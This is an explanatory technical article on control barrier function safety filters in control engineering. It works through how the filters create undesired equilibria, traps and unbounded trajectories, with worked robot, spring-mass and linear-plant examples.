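# Safety filters around learned control policies: how they create new equilibria and affect stability

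## How a safety filter changes a controller

A safety filter is a rule that sits between a controller and the machine it drives. At every moment, the filter takes the controller's command and passes on the closest command that keeps the machine inside a set of safe states. Most commands already do this, so the filter leaves them unchanged. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) lists cars, quadrotors, teams of robots and walking robots among the applications. Part of the appeal is that the safety guarantee does not depend on where the controller came from, so the same filter can be used with a textbook formula or a neural network trained by trial and error.

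The basic filter guarantees that the system stays inside a set, but not that it reaches a target. Ames and colleagues borrow a distinction that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport drew in 1977 between safety (bad things do not happen) and liveness (good things eventually do). Staying inside the set is a safety property, while reaching the target is a liveness property.

### Plants, controllers and resting points

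Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is the list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, fixes what the plant does next: for a cart on a rail, position and velocity. The input u is what the controller gets to choose, such as the force on the cart. Most of the theory of these filters concerns control-affine plants, whose equation is

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x′ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is that rate when the input is zero, and g(x) determines how the input affects each component of it. The dynamics can be nonlinear in the state, but the input enters linearly, so doubling the force on the cart doubles its contribution to the acceleration. A nominal controller is a rule u = k(x) designed or trained for the task. Applying this rule to the plant gives the closed loop x′ = f(x) + g(x)k(x), which runs from any starting state without further input.

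An equilibrium is a state x where x′ = 0. A pendulum has two, hanging and upright. With some friction, the hanging equilibrium is asymptotically stable, meaning that a pendulum that starts near it stays near it and eventually settles at it. The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states that settle at it. For a marble on a dented tray, each dent has its own surrounding area from which the marble rolls into it. If the region of attraction is the whole state space, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable.

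A saddle attracts along some directions and repels along others, like the low point of a mountain pass, where a ball rolls down from the ridge and then off to one side. Only a thin set of starting states, called the saddle's stable manifold, leads to the saddle. For a plant with two state variables, this set is a curve. Almost every trajectory therefore ends up elsewhere, though one that starts close to the stable manifold can stay near the saddle for a long time.

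Engineers can prove stability without solving the equations by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every trajectory. The usual analogy is energy lost to friction. For the plant x′ = −x, V = x² works because V′ = −2x².

### The barrier condition

A function h describes the safe set, with h(x) ≥ 0 on the safe states and h(x) < 0 on the others. For a robot that must stay at least a metre from the centre of a post, h can be the squared distance to that centre minus one. The aim is forward invariance, which means a trajectory that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

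In the 1940s Nagumo proved that, provided the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, a set is invariant exactly when h′ ≥ 0 at every boundary point. That tells a controller nothing until it has reached the boundary. Demanding h′ ≥ 0 everywhere would be far too strict, since the robot could then never come closer to the post than it already is. The control barrier function (CBF) condition sits between the two:

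h′(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0, with α > 0.

The margin h may shrink, but no faster than in proportion to what is left of it. Integrating the inequality gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), which never drops below zero if it starts there or above. The number α is the CBF gain. A large gain lets the state run up to the boundary and brake late, whereas a small one makes the filter step in early. (The general definition replaces αh by any increasing function of h that is zero at zero. Many of the stability proofs use the linear version.)

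A function h is a CBF if at every state some available input meets the condition. The main theorem that Ames and colleagues report is that any Lipschitz continuous controller that meets the condition keeps the safe set forward invariant. Lipschitz continuity means that the command never jumps or changes infinitely steeply with the state. If the condition also holds outside the set, a state that noise or modelling error has pushed out drifts back in. The converse holds for safe sets that are closed and bounded. If any controller can keep the system inside such a set, then h satisfies the general form of the condition there, so in theory the condition is not very restrictive.

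The condition only helps if the input appears in h′, and often it does not. If h limits the cart's position, h′ depends only on the velocity, which the force cannot change instantly. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) defines the relative degree of h as the number of times h must be differentiated before the input appears. In *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, Krstic (2021) gives the example of the distance between two cars, which has relative degree two for an idealised accelerator and three or more for the actual engine throttle. The high-order CBF handles such cases, and Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023) set it out step by step in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*. One defines h₁ = h′ + α₁h, then h₂ = h₁′ + α₂h₁, and so on until the input appears, and requires the last function to be nonnegative. For a cart at distance h = p from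 a wall, with velocity v = p′ and acceleration u, this gives h₁ = v + α₁p and the requirement u ≥ −(α₁ + α₂)v − α₁α₂p. The guaranteed set is smaller than the set where h is nonnegative, because h₁ has to be nonnegative too. With α₁ equal to one per second, a cart ten metres from the wall is outside the guaranteed set if it approaches faster than ten metres per second, even though h is still positive.

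### The closest admissible input

Many inputs usually satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one nearest to the nominal command by solving, at each state,

minimise ‖u − k(x)‖²_G subject to h′(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u. The positive definite matrix G weights the change to each input, so an engineer can, for example, penalize rudder corrections less than aileron corrections.

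With one constraint and no limits on the input, the program has a solution that fits on a line. Write v = u − k(x) for the correction and b = g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) for the direction in input space that raises h fastest. Then define

η(x) = ∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)k(x)) + αh(x).

This is the left-hand side of the barrier condition with the nominal command plugged in, and Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, call it the nominal CBF margin. The constraint now reads η + bᵀv ≥ 0. If η ≥ 0, then v = 0 satisfies it at no cost, and the filter does nothing. If η < 0, the cheapest correction only just satisfies the constraint, so bᵀv = −η. The optimality conditions of the program (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions) say that Gv must be a multiple of b at the minimum. Hence v is a multiple of G⁻¹b, and substituting this into bᵀv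 = −η fixes the multiple:

v = −η G⁻¹b / (bᵀG⁻¹b).

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts its analysis from this formula. The formula requires b to be nonzero wherever η < 0, which the paper ensures by assuming that h is a strict CBF, meaning that some input always satisfies the condition with strict inequality. Input limits invalidate the formula and can leave the program with no solution if h was not designed for them.

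Suppose a robot moves in the plane with its velocity as input, x′ = u, and its nominal controller, u = −x, drives it straight towards the origin. A post stands at (2, 0), and the robot must stay at least one unit from its centre. When the robot reaches (3, 0), on the far side of the post from the origin, h = 0, the gradient of h is (2, 0), and the nominal command is (−3, 0), so η = −6. With G equal to the identity, the correction is 6·(2, 0)/4 = (3, 0). This cancels the nominal command, so the robot stops and stays there. A robot that arrives slightly off the axis slides round the post and reaches the origin, so (3, 0) is a saddle. But any robot that starts on the axis beyond the post still ends up at (3, 0).

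### "Minimal" means minimal now

The filter's optimization program accounts for the size of the current correction but not for where the corrected command leads. A nominal command that passes the current safety check can therefore bring the plant to a state where the filter must intervene heavily or repeatedly. Garg and colleagues note that the literature calls such inputs myopic.

Krstic shows that making the least change at each instant can differ from doing best over time, using the simple plant x′ = u with h = −x and α = 1. For a nominal command u₀, the filter outputs the smaller of u₀ and −x. This is the least change at each x, but it is not optimal over an infinite horizon for the kind of cost he considers, which penalises both nearness to the boundary and departures from the nominal command. Doubling the correction gives −x − |u₀ + x|, which is optimal for such a cost. However, he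 starts with a controller and derives a cost that it minimises, so the result is a weak reason to double corrections in practice.

How much a safety filter's myopia hurts performance depends on the task. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, simulated a simplified quadrotor flying past two spherical obstacles. They compared the ordinary filter with one that also uses a neural network's estimate of future corrections, under the same hard barrier constraints, and added up the squared corrections over each flight. Over 100 starting states not used in training, the second filter cut the mean total by about half, and this result held across three separately trained networks. The test used only one arrangement of obstacles, and total correction doesn't show whether the quadrotor reached its destination.

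### A second set of dynamics

Once the filter is in the loop, the plant no longer follows the closed loop that the designer analysed. It follows

x′ = f(x) + g(x)k(x) where η(x) ≥ 0,

x′ = f(x) + g(x)k(x) + g(x)v(x) where η(x) < 0.

The second line is the active mode. The correction fades to zero as η does, so the two sets of dynamics agree on the surface η = 0, and a trajectory crosses it with no jump in velocity. In the active mode the constraint holds with equality, so h′ = −αh. The filter thus sets how h changes, but the rest of the state moves under dynamics that nobody chose. For linear plants, the growth or decay rates of this remaining motion are the invariant zeros of the constraint. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives both modes for a linear plant, a linear nominal controller and a constraint with a flat boundary. The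 nominal mode is x′ = A₀x, where A₀ is Hurwitz (all its eigenvalues have negative real part, so every motion dies out). The active mode is x′ = Ãx + b̃, where Ã need not be Hurwitz.

Even if a Lyapunov function V decreases along every nominal trajectory, the stability proof can fail when the filter is active, because the filter's correction v adds the term ∇V(x)ᵀg(x)v(x) to V's rate of change. The filter chooses v to enforce the safety constraint on h, without reference to V, so this term can have either sign. If the goal lies strictly inside the safe set, η equals αh there, which is positive, so the filter is inactive in a neighbourhood of the goal and the goal stays locally stable. However, the filter can still shrink the region of attraction.

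Mestres and colleagues assume very favourable conditions, with a nominal controller that brings every state to the goal, a goal inside the safe set, and a valid h. They show that the filtered system can still fail in three ways. First, it can have undesired equilibria that the nominal loop lacks, like the robot's resting point behind its post. These occur at boundary points where the correction exactly cancels the nominal motion. Second, its trajectories can be unbounded. In Kiss and colleagues' simulated car example, the filter keeps the sideslip angle (the angle between where the car points and where it travels) within its limit while the yaw rate grows without end. Third, the state can settle onto a closed orbit and oscillate forever. In all three cases h stays at or above zero, so a log of constraint violations would be empty.

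Stopping at the boundary is a failure when the target is safe and the nominal controller would have reached it. Krstic allows an operator to command a target outside the safe set, and in that case the filter should stop the system at the boundary.

The evidence on these effects varies in strength. Proofs hold for every plant that meets their assumptions, which include known equations and usually a nominal controller already known to be stable. Constructed examples, with coefficients chosen to produce a behaviour, show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. Simulations test modified filters on a model the designer chose, and hardware tests add sampling, delay and sensor noise. Experiments with learned policies use a trained network as the nominal controller instead of the formula used in the theorems, and there is often no proof that the network would reach the goal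 even without the filter.

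## Proofs about where the filter creates new resting points

The robot that came to rest at (3, 0), behind its post, illustrates a general result. For a filter with a single barrier condition, a few lines of algebra locate every undesired equilibrium, and in the plane a few more lines show which ones attract nearby states. An undesired equilibrium that is asymptotically stable is a trap, because trajectories from a whole region of starting states converge to it. The nominal velocity, F(x) = f(x) + g(x)k(x), is the rate of change of the state when the filter leaves the command unchanged.

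### Why they all lie on the boundary

Where the filter is inactive, the plant moves with velocity F and can rest only where the nominal loop rests. An undesired equilibrium must therefore lie where the filter is active, and there h′ = −αh. The state does not change at an equilibrium, so h′ = 0. Since α is positive, h = 0.

Mestres and colleagues state this as a lemma for control-affine plants of any dimension, under the same favourable conditions as before. The reasoning also covers the high-order construction for a cart and a wall. When the filter is active, it enforces h₁′ = −α₂h₁, so h₁ = 0 when the cart is at rest. Since h₁ = h′ + α₁h and h′ = 0 at rest, h = 0 as well.

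The same lemma turns the search for these points into an equation. At an undesired equilibrium F + gv = 0, and inserting the earlier formula for the correction v gives

F(x) = δ g(x)G⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇h(x), with h(x) = 0 and δ < 0.

With b = gᵀ∇h as before, δ equals η/(bᵀG⁻¹b), which is negative exactly where the filter is active. Conversely, any boundary point that satisfies the equation with a negative δ is an undesired equilibrium. An engineer who knows the plant's equations can therefore look for these points without simulating trajectories, though complicated plants may require a numerical solver. Solutions with a positive δ are harmless because the nominal velocity there already points back into the safe set, so the filter does nothing.

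∇h points away from the obstacle at right angles to its surface. The matrix gG⁻¹gᵀ maps it to the direction in which the filter's correction moves the state. If every state variable has its own input and the filter weights all corrections equally, this matrix is the identity, and the equation means that the nominal velocity points straight into the obstacle. The filter would leave any sideways component unchanged, and the plant would move along the surface.

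With fewer inputs than state variables, the filter can push only in the directions that g supplies, so a new resting point requires F to lie in one of those directions. For a linear plant with two state variables and one input, x′ = Ax + Bu, new resting points can occur only at boundary points where Ax is parallel to B, and these points lie on a line through the origin. The nominal gains do not appear in that condition. They also don't affect how the plant moves while the filter is active, because with a single input the equality h′ = −αh determines the command. Retuning the nominal controller does change where the filter is active.

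### The robot and the post, worked through

We return to the robot x′ = u with a post of radius one centred at (2, 0) and equal weights on both inputs, and give the nominal controller two gains, u = −(k₁x₁, k₂x₂). The gain k₁ sets how hard the controller pulls the robot along the axis through the post and the goal, and k₂ sets how hard it pulls the robot sideways towards that axis. The earlier example had k₁ = k₂ = 1.

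A point on the post's surface has coordinates (2 + cos θ, sin θ), where θ = 0 is the side facing away from the goal. On the surface the filter removes the part of the nominal velocity that points into the post and leaves the part along the tangent (−sin θ, cos θ). The scalar product of the nominal velocity with this tangent gives the speed round the post, which for a radius of one is also the rate of change of θ:

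θ′ = k₁(2 + cos θ) sin θ − k₂ sin θ cos θ = sin θ [2k₁ + (k₁ − k₂) cos θ].

The formula applies wherever the nominal velocity points into the post. On the side nearest the goal, the nominal velocity points away from the post, so the robot moves away.

At θ = 0 the speed is zero whatever the gains, so (3, 0) is always an undesired equilibrium. For small θ the formula becomes θ′ ≈ (3k₁ − k₂)θ. The 3k₁ term appears because the controller drives the robot into the post at speed 3k₁ and the post's surface curves away, so part of that drive pushes a slightly displaced robot further round the side. The k₂ term appears because the sideways gain pulls the robot back to the axis. The point (3, 0) is a saddle if the push is stronger (k₂ < 3k₁) and a trap if the pull is stronger (k₂ > 3k₁).

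When k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 5, the bracket also vanishes at cos θ = 1/2, which adds two equilibria at ±60°, at about (2.5, ±0.87). Small displacements along the surface grow at rate 3 there, so both are saddles. A robot that touches the post anywhere between them slides to (3, 0) and stays there. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2024) published this case in *Equilibria and Their Stability Do Not Depend on the Control Barrier Function* and found the same three equilibria with the same stability. Raising k₂ further moves the saddles towards ±90°, so the robot gets trapped from a larger part of the post's far half.

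For a post of radius r at distance d from the goal, the same calculation gives a threshold of k₂ = (1 + d/r)k₁. A small, distant post therefore creates a trap only if k₂ is much larger than k₁, while a large post that almost reaches the goal creates one once k₂ is a little over twice k₁.

Swapping the gains to k₁ = 5 and k₂ = 1 changes the bracket to 10 + 4 cos θ, which is never zero, and the only undesired equilibrium is a saddle at (3, 0). The nominal loop has eigenvalues −1 and −5 in both cases, and the two controllers differ only by a 90° rotation. More generally, Mestres and colleagues prove that for a planar linear plant with two inputs and a round obstacle, and for any two negative eigenvalues, some nominal controller with those eigenvalues gives a trap and another gives a single saddle. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the nominal loop's eigenvalues alone whether the filter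 will add a trap.

A saddle just short of the threshold can also act much like a trap for a while. With k₁ = k₂ = 1 s⁻¹, a robot on the surface one degree off the axis takes about 2.4 seconds to slide to the side of the post, at 90 degrees. Raising k₂ to 2.9 s⁻¹ increases that time to about 29 seconds.

### What the gain and the choice of h can change

Changing the CBF gain α cannot remove an equilibrium that the filter creates on the boundary of the safe set. The gain enters the filter through the product αh, which is zero on the boundary, so α does not appear in the equilibrium equation.

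The gain α does not change the trap's stability either. In *Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2024) computed the Jacobian of the filtered system at an undesired equilibrium, the matrix whose eigenvalues are the local rates of growth and decay. If gG⁻¹gᵀ is constant, as they assumed, one eigenvalue is always −α and the others do not depend on α. This is because the filter is active in a whole neighbourhood of the point, so h decays there at exactly the rate α, while the other eigenvalues describe motion along the boundary. For the robot behind the post, the two eigenvalues are −α and 3k₁ − k₂. A larger gain only makes the linearised motion approach the surface faster.

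Every undesired equilibrium therefore attracts nearby trajectories along at least one direction. In two dimensions, it must be either a saddle or a stable equilibrium, except in borderline cases where the second eigenvalue is zero.

Choosing a different function h for the same safe set does not remove the boundary equilibria either, as Chen and colleagues show in their paper on the choice of CBF. For the post, h could be the distance to its centre minus one, the squared distance minus one, or either of these multiplied by a positive function of the state. Two such functions are zero on the same surface, so their gradients there point in the same direction. On the boundary the barrier condition reduces to ∇hᵀ(f + gu) ≥ 0, and swapping one function for the other multiplies this inequality by a positive number. The same inputs satisfy it, so the filter picks the same command and the plant moves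 with the same velocity at every boundary point. This leaves equilibria on the boundary unchanged, along with any trajectory that stays entirely on it.

The stability argument also needs second derivatives, because it concerns states near the boundary as well as on it. The proof covers any valid CBF built from a given h by smooth increasing rescalings, multiplication by smooth positive functions, sums of these, or repetitions of these steps. Replacing h with one of these CBFs can change only the Jacobian eigenvalue set by the gain. The results also hold for several obstacles that do not touch, because only one barrier condition matters near any boundary point. The proof does not cover obstacles whose surfaces meet in a corner.

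Raising the filter's gain does not always enlarge the goal's region of attraction, as one example is enough to show. Chen and colleagues simulated the post with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 5 for two choices of h and for gains of 1 and 10. With the ordinary squared distance, the larger gain enlarged the region. With the squared distance multiplied by a positive function that grows away from the point (5, 1), the larger gain shrank it. At a gain of 10 the choice of h made hardly any difference, and they suggest that a filter with a high gain acts only in a thin layer around the obstacle. These comparisons are read from four plots of this one example.

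The weighting matrix G appears in the equilibrium equation. Suppose the robot's filter weights squared sideways corrections by w and squared corrections along the axis by 1. Repeating the calculation near (3, 0) gives a rate of 3k₁/w − k₂ along the surface. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 5, any w below 0.6 turns the trap into a saddle, because the filter then relies more on pushing the robot sideways. G can have this effect only when the plant has more than one input, because with one input it is a single number and cancels.

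### Counting saddles and traps in the plane

For plants with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues can count undesired equilibria by type even where the equation is too hard to solve. They assume that the conditions of their lemma hold and that there are finitely many undesired equilibria, each a saddle or a trap. Let k be the number of undesired equilibria. If the unsafe set is bounded and connected (in one piece), k is odd, with (k + 1)/2 saddles and (k − 1)/2 traps. If the safe set is compact (closed and bounded) and connected, k is even and half of them are saddles.

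The proof counts regions of safe states. The first step is to choose a gain high enough to exclude closed orbits and runaway trajectories near the obstacle. This is allowed because the gain affects neither the equilibria nor their type. Every trajectory then converges to an equilibrium. The trajectories that converge to saddles form curves that no other trajectory can cross. These curves divide the safe states into regions, each containing exactly one stable equilibrium, which is either a trap or the goal.

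Each saddle makes one cut through the safe states, and each resulting piece contains either one trap or the goal. Around a bounded obstacle, the safe states form a ring. One cut from the inner edge to the outer edge leaves the ring in one piece, two cuts make two pieces, and so on, so there is one more saddle than there are traps. If the safe states form a disc instead, the first cut already makes two pieces, so there are as many saddles as traps. The post example fits the rule for obstacles, with one saddle and no trap when the gains are equal, and two saddles and one trap when they are 1 and 5.

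The statement about compact safe sets needs a condition that Mestres and colleagues don't give, which is that the set has no holes. The cutting argument works under that condition. If the post stands inside a round room of radius ten centred on the goal, with equal gains, the safe set is compact and connected. But the nominal velocity points inwards all along the outer wall, so the only undesired equilibrium is the saddle at (3, 0), which contradicts the claim that the number of undesired equilibria is even.

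The even number of undesired equilibria in such a set can be zero. For example, if h = c − V, where V is a Lyapunov function of the nominal loop, then h increases along every nominal trajectory and the filter never has to act. Mestres and colleagues also prove that there are no undesired equilibria for a linear planar plant with one input and a bounded safe set whose smooth boundary meets every ray from the goal exactly once.

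With two inputs, though, the filter can trap the state away from the goal even when the safe set is convex. Their example has x′ = u, a safe disc of radius √10 centred at (0, 2), and the nominal controller u = (−5x₁ + 8x₂, −2x₁ + 3x₂). Both eigenvalues of the nominal loop are −1, so it is stable, but many of its trajectories move away from the goal before returning to it. At the boundary point (3, 3), the nominal velocity is (9, 3), which points directly out of the disc and away from the goal. The filter removes this velocity, so the state stays at (3, 3). The straight line from there to the goal lies entirely inside the safe set, but neither the nominal controller nor the filter searches for such a path.

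The new equilibria depend on the obstacle's shape as well as the controller. For an elliptical obstacle and a linear planar plant with one input, Mestres and colleagues find exactly one undesired equilibrium, always a saddle, for any stabilising linear controller. With two inputs, there can be three undesired equilibria. A dented obstacle is worse because it can create a stable equilibrium that traps the robot. When they place a peanut-shaped obstacle across the robot's path, they find such a trap in the dent on the side away from the target, for every pair of positive gains. The surface there curves towards the robot instead of away from it, so the head-on drive pushes a displaced robot back to the middle of the dent, as does the sideways gain.

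They also construct a plant with one input and a U-shaped obstacle for which every stabilising linear controller leaves a trap inside the U. The result is less surprising given that the nominal gains drop out of the active mode. The argument leaves open whether a nonlinear nominal controller could avoid the trap, for instance by keeping the filter inactive at that point.

The assumption of finitely many equilibria can also fail. Mestres and colleagues give a plant with x₁′ = −x₂ and x₂′ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, and a safe set whose lower boundary runs flat along x₂ = 0 from x₁ = −2 to x₁ = −1. On that stretch x₁ is constant because x₂ is zero, and x₂ is constant because the filter stops it from falling. Every point of the segment is therefore an undesired equilibrium, for every stabilising linear controller, weighting and gain. With their gain of 10, a state at height x₂ above the segment with the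 filter active drifts left by x₂/10 before it stops, provided it stays above the flat stretch. A small disturbance along the segment moves the resting point permanently, because the new point is also an equilibrium.

### Why one saddle is the best case

With a bounded obstacle in the plane, the number of undesired equilibria is always odd, so there is at least one. More generally, if the unsafe set is bounded, no continuous feedback law, whether or not it uses a CBF, can both keep the system safe and bring every safe state to a stable goal. Mestres and colleagues use this result, which they trace to a 1987 paper by Koditschek on robot navigation.

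Suppose a control law could bring the robot to the goal from every starting point without hitting the post. Place a robot at every point of a closed loop around the post and let them all run, each ignoring the others. Because trajectories depend continuously on where they start, the robots always form an unbroken loop. After some finite time, they are all inside a small disc around the goal, to one side of the post. The loop has then come off the post without breaking or passing through it, which is impossible in a plane, so no such law exists. In three dimensions, the same argument works for a ball, with a closed surface around it in place of the loop.

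At least one undesired equilibrium must therefore remain, and the least harmful case is a single saddle, which only a thin set of starting states reaches. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a single unstable undesired equilibrium as the best one can expect from a linear nominal controller and a round obstacle. In their paper on planar systems, Chen and colleagues prove that for a linear plant, an elliptical obstacle, a single saddle and a sufficiently high CBF gain, every safe trajectory that starts outside the saddle's stable manifold reaches the goal. They also show that with two inputs one can always compute a nominal controller that gives this outcome. A design that does better would need a control command that is discontinuous somewhere.

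### Programs that also pursue the goal

A pure filter leaves the goal to the nominal controller. An older design puts both aims into one optimisation program, and it was there that researchers first identified stable undesired equilibria. The program uses a control Lyapunov function (CLF). Unlike an ordinary Lyapunov function, it need not decrease by itself, but at every state some input can make it decrease at a required rate γ(V). At each state it solves

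minimise ½‖u‖² + ½ps² subject to V′(x, u) + γ(V(x)) ≤ s and h′(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0.

The slack s lets the program violate the Lyapunov condition when it conflicts with safety, and the positive number p sets how heavily the violation is penalized. The barrier condition has no slack.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada showed in 2020 that this program can create traps even for the simplest plant, x′ = u, with a round obstacle. Chen and colleagues reran one of those examples in the paper on the choice of CBF. The example uses V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²) and an obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). The program creates a trap at (0, 4.5), directly behind the obstacle, and two more equilibria at about (±1.37, 3.6). The geometry is that of the earlier post example, rotated by 90 degrees. Because the plant has no drift, it can rest on the boundary only where the gradients of V and h are parallel, and a nominal controller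 u = −∇V would produce the same points. That controller's sideways gain is six times its gain along the axis, which exceeds the threshold of 1 + 3/1.5 = 3 for this obstacle.

Reis and colleagues assumed that the inputs can move the state in every direction. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, dropped that assumption and characterised all the equilibria from the existence of a CLF and a CBF alone. On the boundary, the plant's drift f must balance a push down the gradient of V and a push up the gradient of h. The program can also create equilibria in the interior of the safe set, at states where

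f(x) = pγ(V(x)) g(x)g(x)ᵀ∇V(x)

and the barrier condition is inactive. There the drift carries the state away from the goal, the Lyapunov term pulls it back, and the program settles for a draw because a stronger input would cost more than the slack it saves.

For example, the single-state plant x′ = x + u drifts away from zero without control. With V = x²/2 and γ(V) = V, the interior condition becomes x = p(x²/2)x, which holds at zero and at x = ±√(2/p). Very near zero, the program applies almost no input because the slack it needs is tiny and the penalty on its square is negligible. The drift therefore pushes the state outwards until it settles at one of the other two points, which lie at ±0.1 when p = 200. Increasing the slack penalty p moves these points closer to zero but never onto it.

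Tan and Dimarogonas propose a modified program that removes the interior equilibria and makes the goal locally stable. Chen and colleagues state that undesirable equilibria occur only on the boundary, even for programs that contain a CLF. The two results are mathematically consistent but use different baselines. Chen and colleagues compare the system with one that uses the same program without the barrier condition, and that system already has the interior equilibria. The one-dimensional plant supports this, since it settles at ±√(2/p) even with no obstacle.

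## Proofs for linear plants: when the state grows without bound

The filtered state can settle at an unwanted equilibrium, but it can also grow without bound while h stays nonnegative. Whether unbounded growth can happen depends largely on the shape of the safe set. A high enough CBF gain prevents it around a bounded obstacle, but an infinite flat boundary can make it unavoidable for any controller that keeps the system safe.

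### Bounded boundaries

Mestres and colleagues prove the positive result for control-affine plants, under the same favourable conditions as before and for a safe set whose boundary is bounded. Each compact region whose boundary is safe has a threshold gain, above which every trajectory that starts from a safe state in that region stays bounded.

If the safe set is bounded, trajectories that stay in it are bounded too. Otherwise the unsafe set is bounded, like the post, and the proof uses a Lyapunov function V of the nominal loop. It takes a level of V high enough that the region below it contains both the obstacle and the starting states, with h positive all along the region's edge. On that edge, h has a positive lower bound and its nominal rate of change is bounded below, so a large enough α makes the nominal CBF margin η nonnegative. The filter is then inactive along the whole edge, so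 V decreases there as it does in the nominal loop, and no trajectory leaves the region.

For the robot with u = −x and a post of radius one at (2, 0), the tightest point on the edge of the disc of radius four around the goal is (4, 0). There, h = 3 and the nominal command changes h at a rate of −16, so any gain above 16/3 is enough. This threshold is sufficient but not necessary, because a direct calculation for this robot shows that the filter never increases the distance to the goal, whatever the gain.

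### Safe sets that force divergence

A mass on a spring shows what can go wrong when the boundary is unbounded. Let x₁ be its position and x₂ its velocity, with

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ − 2ζx₂ + u, h = −0.5x₁ + x₂ + 1.

The damping ratio ζ is positive, so the spring and damper bring the mass to the origin by themselves, and the nominal controller is u = 0. The example is less special than it looks. Kiss and colleagues show that a change of coordinates brings every controllable planar linear plant with one input, a stabilising linear controller and a flat constraint of relative degree one into this form, with other numbers in h. (A plant is controllable if its inputs can steer the state from any point to any other.)

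Safety here means x₂ ≥ 0.5x₁ − 1. Since x₂ is the rate of change of x₁, every safe trajectory satisfies x₁′ ≥ 0.5(x₁ − 2). A mass that starts at x₁ = 3 and stays safe must therefore keep moving outwards, and its position at time t is at least 2 + e^(0.5t). It can't come back because every state with x₁ > 2 and negative velocity is unsafe.

The point (3, 0.5) lies on the boundary. With the filter in place, a trajectory starting there keeps the filter active and h at zero, so x₁ = 2 + e^(0.5t), and after ten time units the mass is at about 150. With ζ = 0.5, the filter must supply the command u = 2 + 1.75e^(0.5t), which also grows. An actuator limited to 10 would reach its limit after about three time units, and h would then go negative.

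The general argument has the same form. Write a flat constraint as h = cᵀx + d with d > 0, for a linear plant x′ = Ax + Bu. Suppose there is a nonzero vector q, a number z > 0 and a number μ ≥ 0 with

qᵀB = 0 and qᵀA = zqᵀ + μcᵀ.

The first condition means that the input cannot directly change qᵀx. The second gives (qᵀx)′ = zqᵀx + μcᵀx, which is at least zqᵀx − μd as long as the state is safe. So once zqᵀx exceeds μd, qᵀx grows forever. In the spring example, q = (1, 0), z = 0.5 and μ = 1, and the dangerous states are those with x₁ > 2.

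Mestres and colleagues state this for any locally Lipschitz controller, but the inequality relies on the state being safe at every moment, so the result covers only controllers that keep the system safe. The unfiltered spring does return from x₁ = 3, but it passes through unsafe states on the way.

They also claim that every linear plant with fewer inputs than state variables has some half-space safe set of this kind, because one can pick q and z first and then solve for c. This requires the plant to be controllable. In x₁′ = −x₁, x₂′ = u, for example, the first component decays to zero whatever the controller does and the input steers the second directly, so no half-plane forces divergence. The construction works for controllable plants, but the resulting constraint may not be one an engineer would want.

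### The two modes of a linear plant

When the nominal controller is also linear, u = −Kx, one can write out the filtered system completely. Mestres and colleagues do this in their paper on linear plants, assuming that A₀ = A − BK is Hurwitz and that d > 0, so that the goal at the origin is strictly safe. Take first a constraint of relative degree one. The nominal CBF margin is

η(x) = cᵀ(A₀ + αI)x + αd.

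The correction moves the state along the vector w = BG⁻¹Bᵀc / (cᵀBG⁻¹Bᵀc), which has the scale that makes cᵀw = 1. The earlier formula for the correction adds −η(x)w to the nominal velocity A₀x, so the active mode is x′ = Ãx + b̃ with

Ã = A₀ − wcᵀ(A₀ + αI) and b̃ = −αdw.

Multiplying Ã on the left by cᵀ gives cᵀÃ = −αcᵀ, so −α is again an eigenvalue. If v is an eigenvector for any other eigenvalue λ, then λcᵀv = −αcᵀv, so cᵀv = 0 and v is parallel to the boundary. For such a v, the formula reduces to Ãv = (I − wcᵀ)A₀v, which is the nominal velocity minus the part that the filter removes.

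With a single input, w is B divided by cᵀB, so the matrix I − wcᵀ maps B to zero and the term BK drops out of Ã. The remaining rates therefore depend only on the plant and the constraint, and they are the constraint's invariant zeros. A number z is an invariant zero if some input makes the state move as x₀e^(zt), for a fixed nonzero x₀, while cᵀx stays at zero. In the spring example, holding h constant makes any change in velocity equal to half the change in position, so the invariant zero is 0.5.

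If a constraint has relative degree r and the filter uses the high-order construction with gains α₁ to α_r, the active mode has r eigenvalues at −α₁ to −α_r. With one input and n state variables, the other n − r eigenvalues are again the invariant zeros.

With several inputs, the filter can meet the constraint in several ways, and the other rates also depend on K and G. For example, suppose a robot has dynamics x′ = u, equal weights and the nominal controller u = (−k₁x₁, −k₂x₂). If a wall limits x₁, the robot slides along the wall at rate −k₂, which the designer sets.

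### What the active-mode rates decide

The equation Ãx + b̃ = 0 has exactly one solution p if Ã is invertible, so the filter can add at most one equilibrium. The point p is a real equilibrium only if it lies where the filter is active. For relative degree one, a short calculation gives

η(p) = αd · det A₀ / det Ã.

The filter is active at p if the two determinants have opposite signs. Complex pairs of eigenvalues contribute positive factors, and every real eigenvalue of A₀ is negative, so the signs differ exactly when Ã has an odd number of positive real eigenvalues. Mestres and colleagues prove for every relative degree that, when Ã is invertible, the origin is the only equilibrium if and only if this number is even. If Ã is singular, there are either infinitely many extra equilibria or none.

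The spring example has one positive eigenvalue, 0.5, and its second equilibrium, at (2, 0), is a saddle with rates −α and 0.5. The set of states with x₁ < 2 that return to the origin depends on the gain, and Kiss and colleagues work it out exactly.

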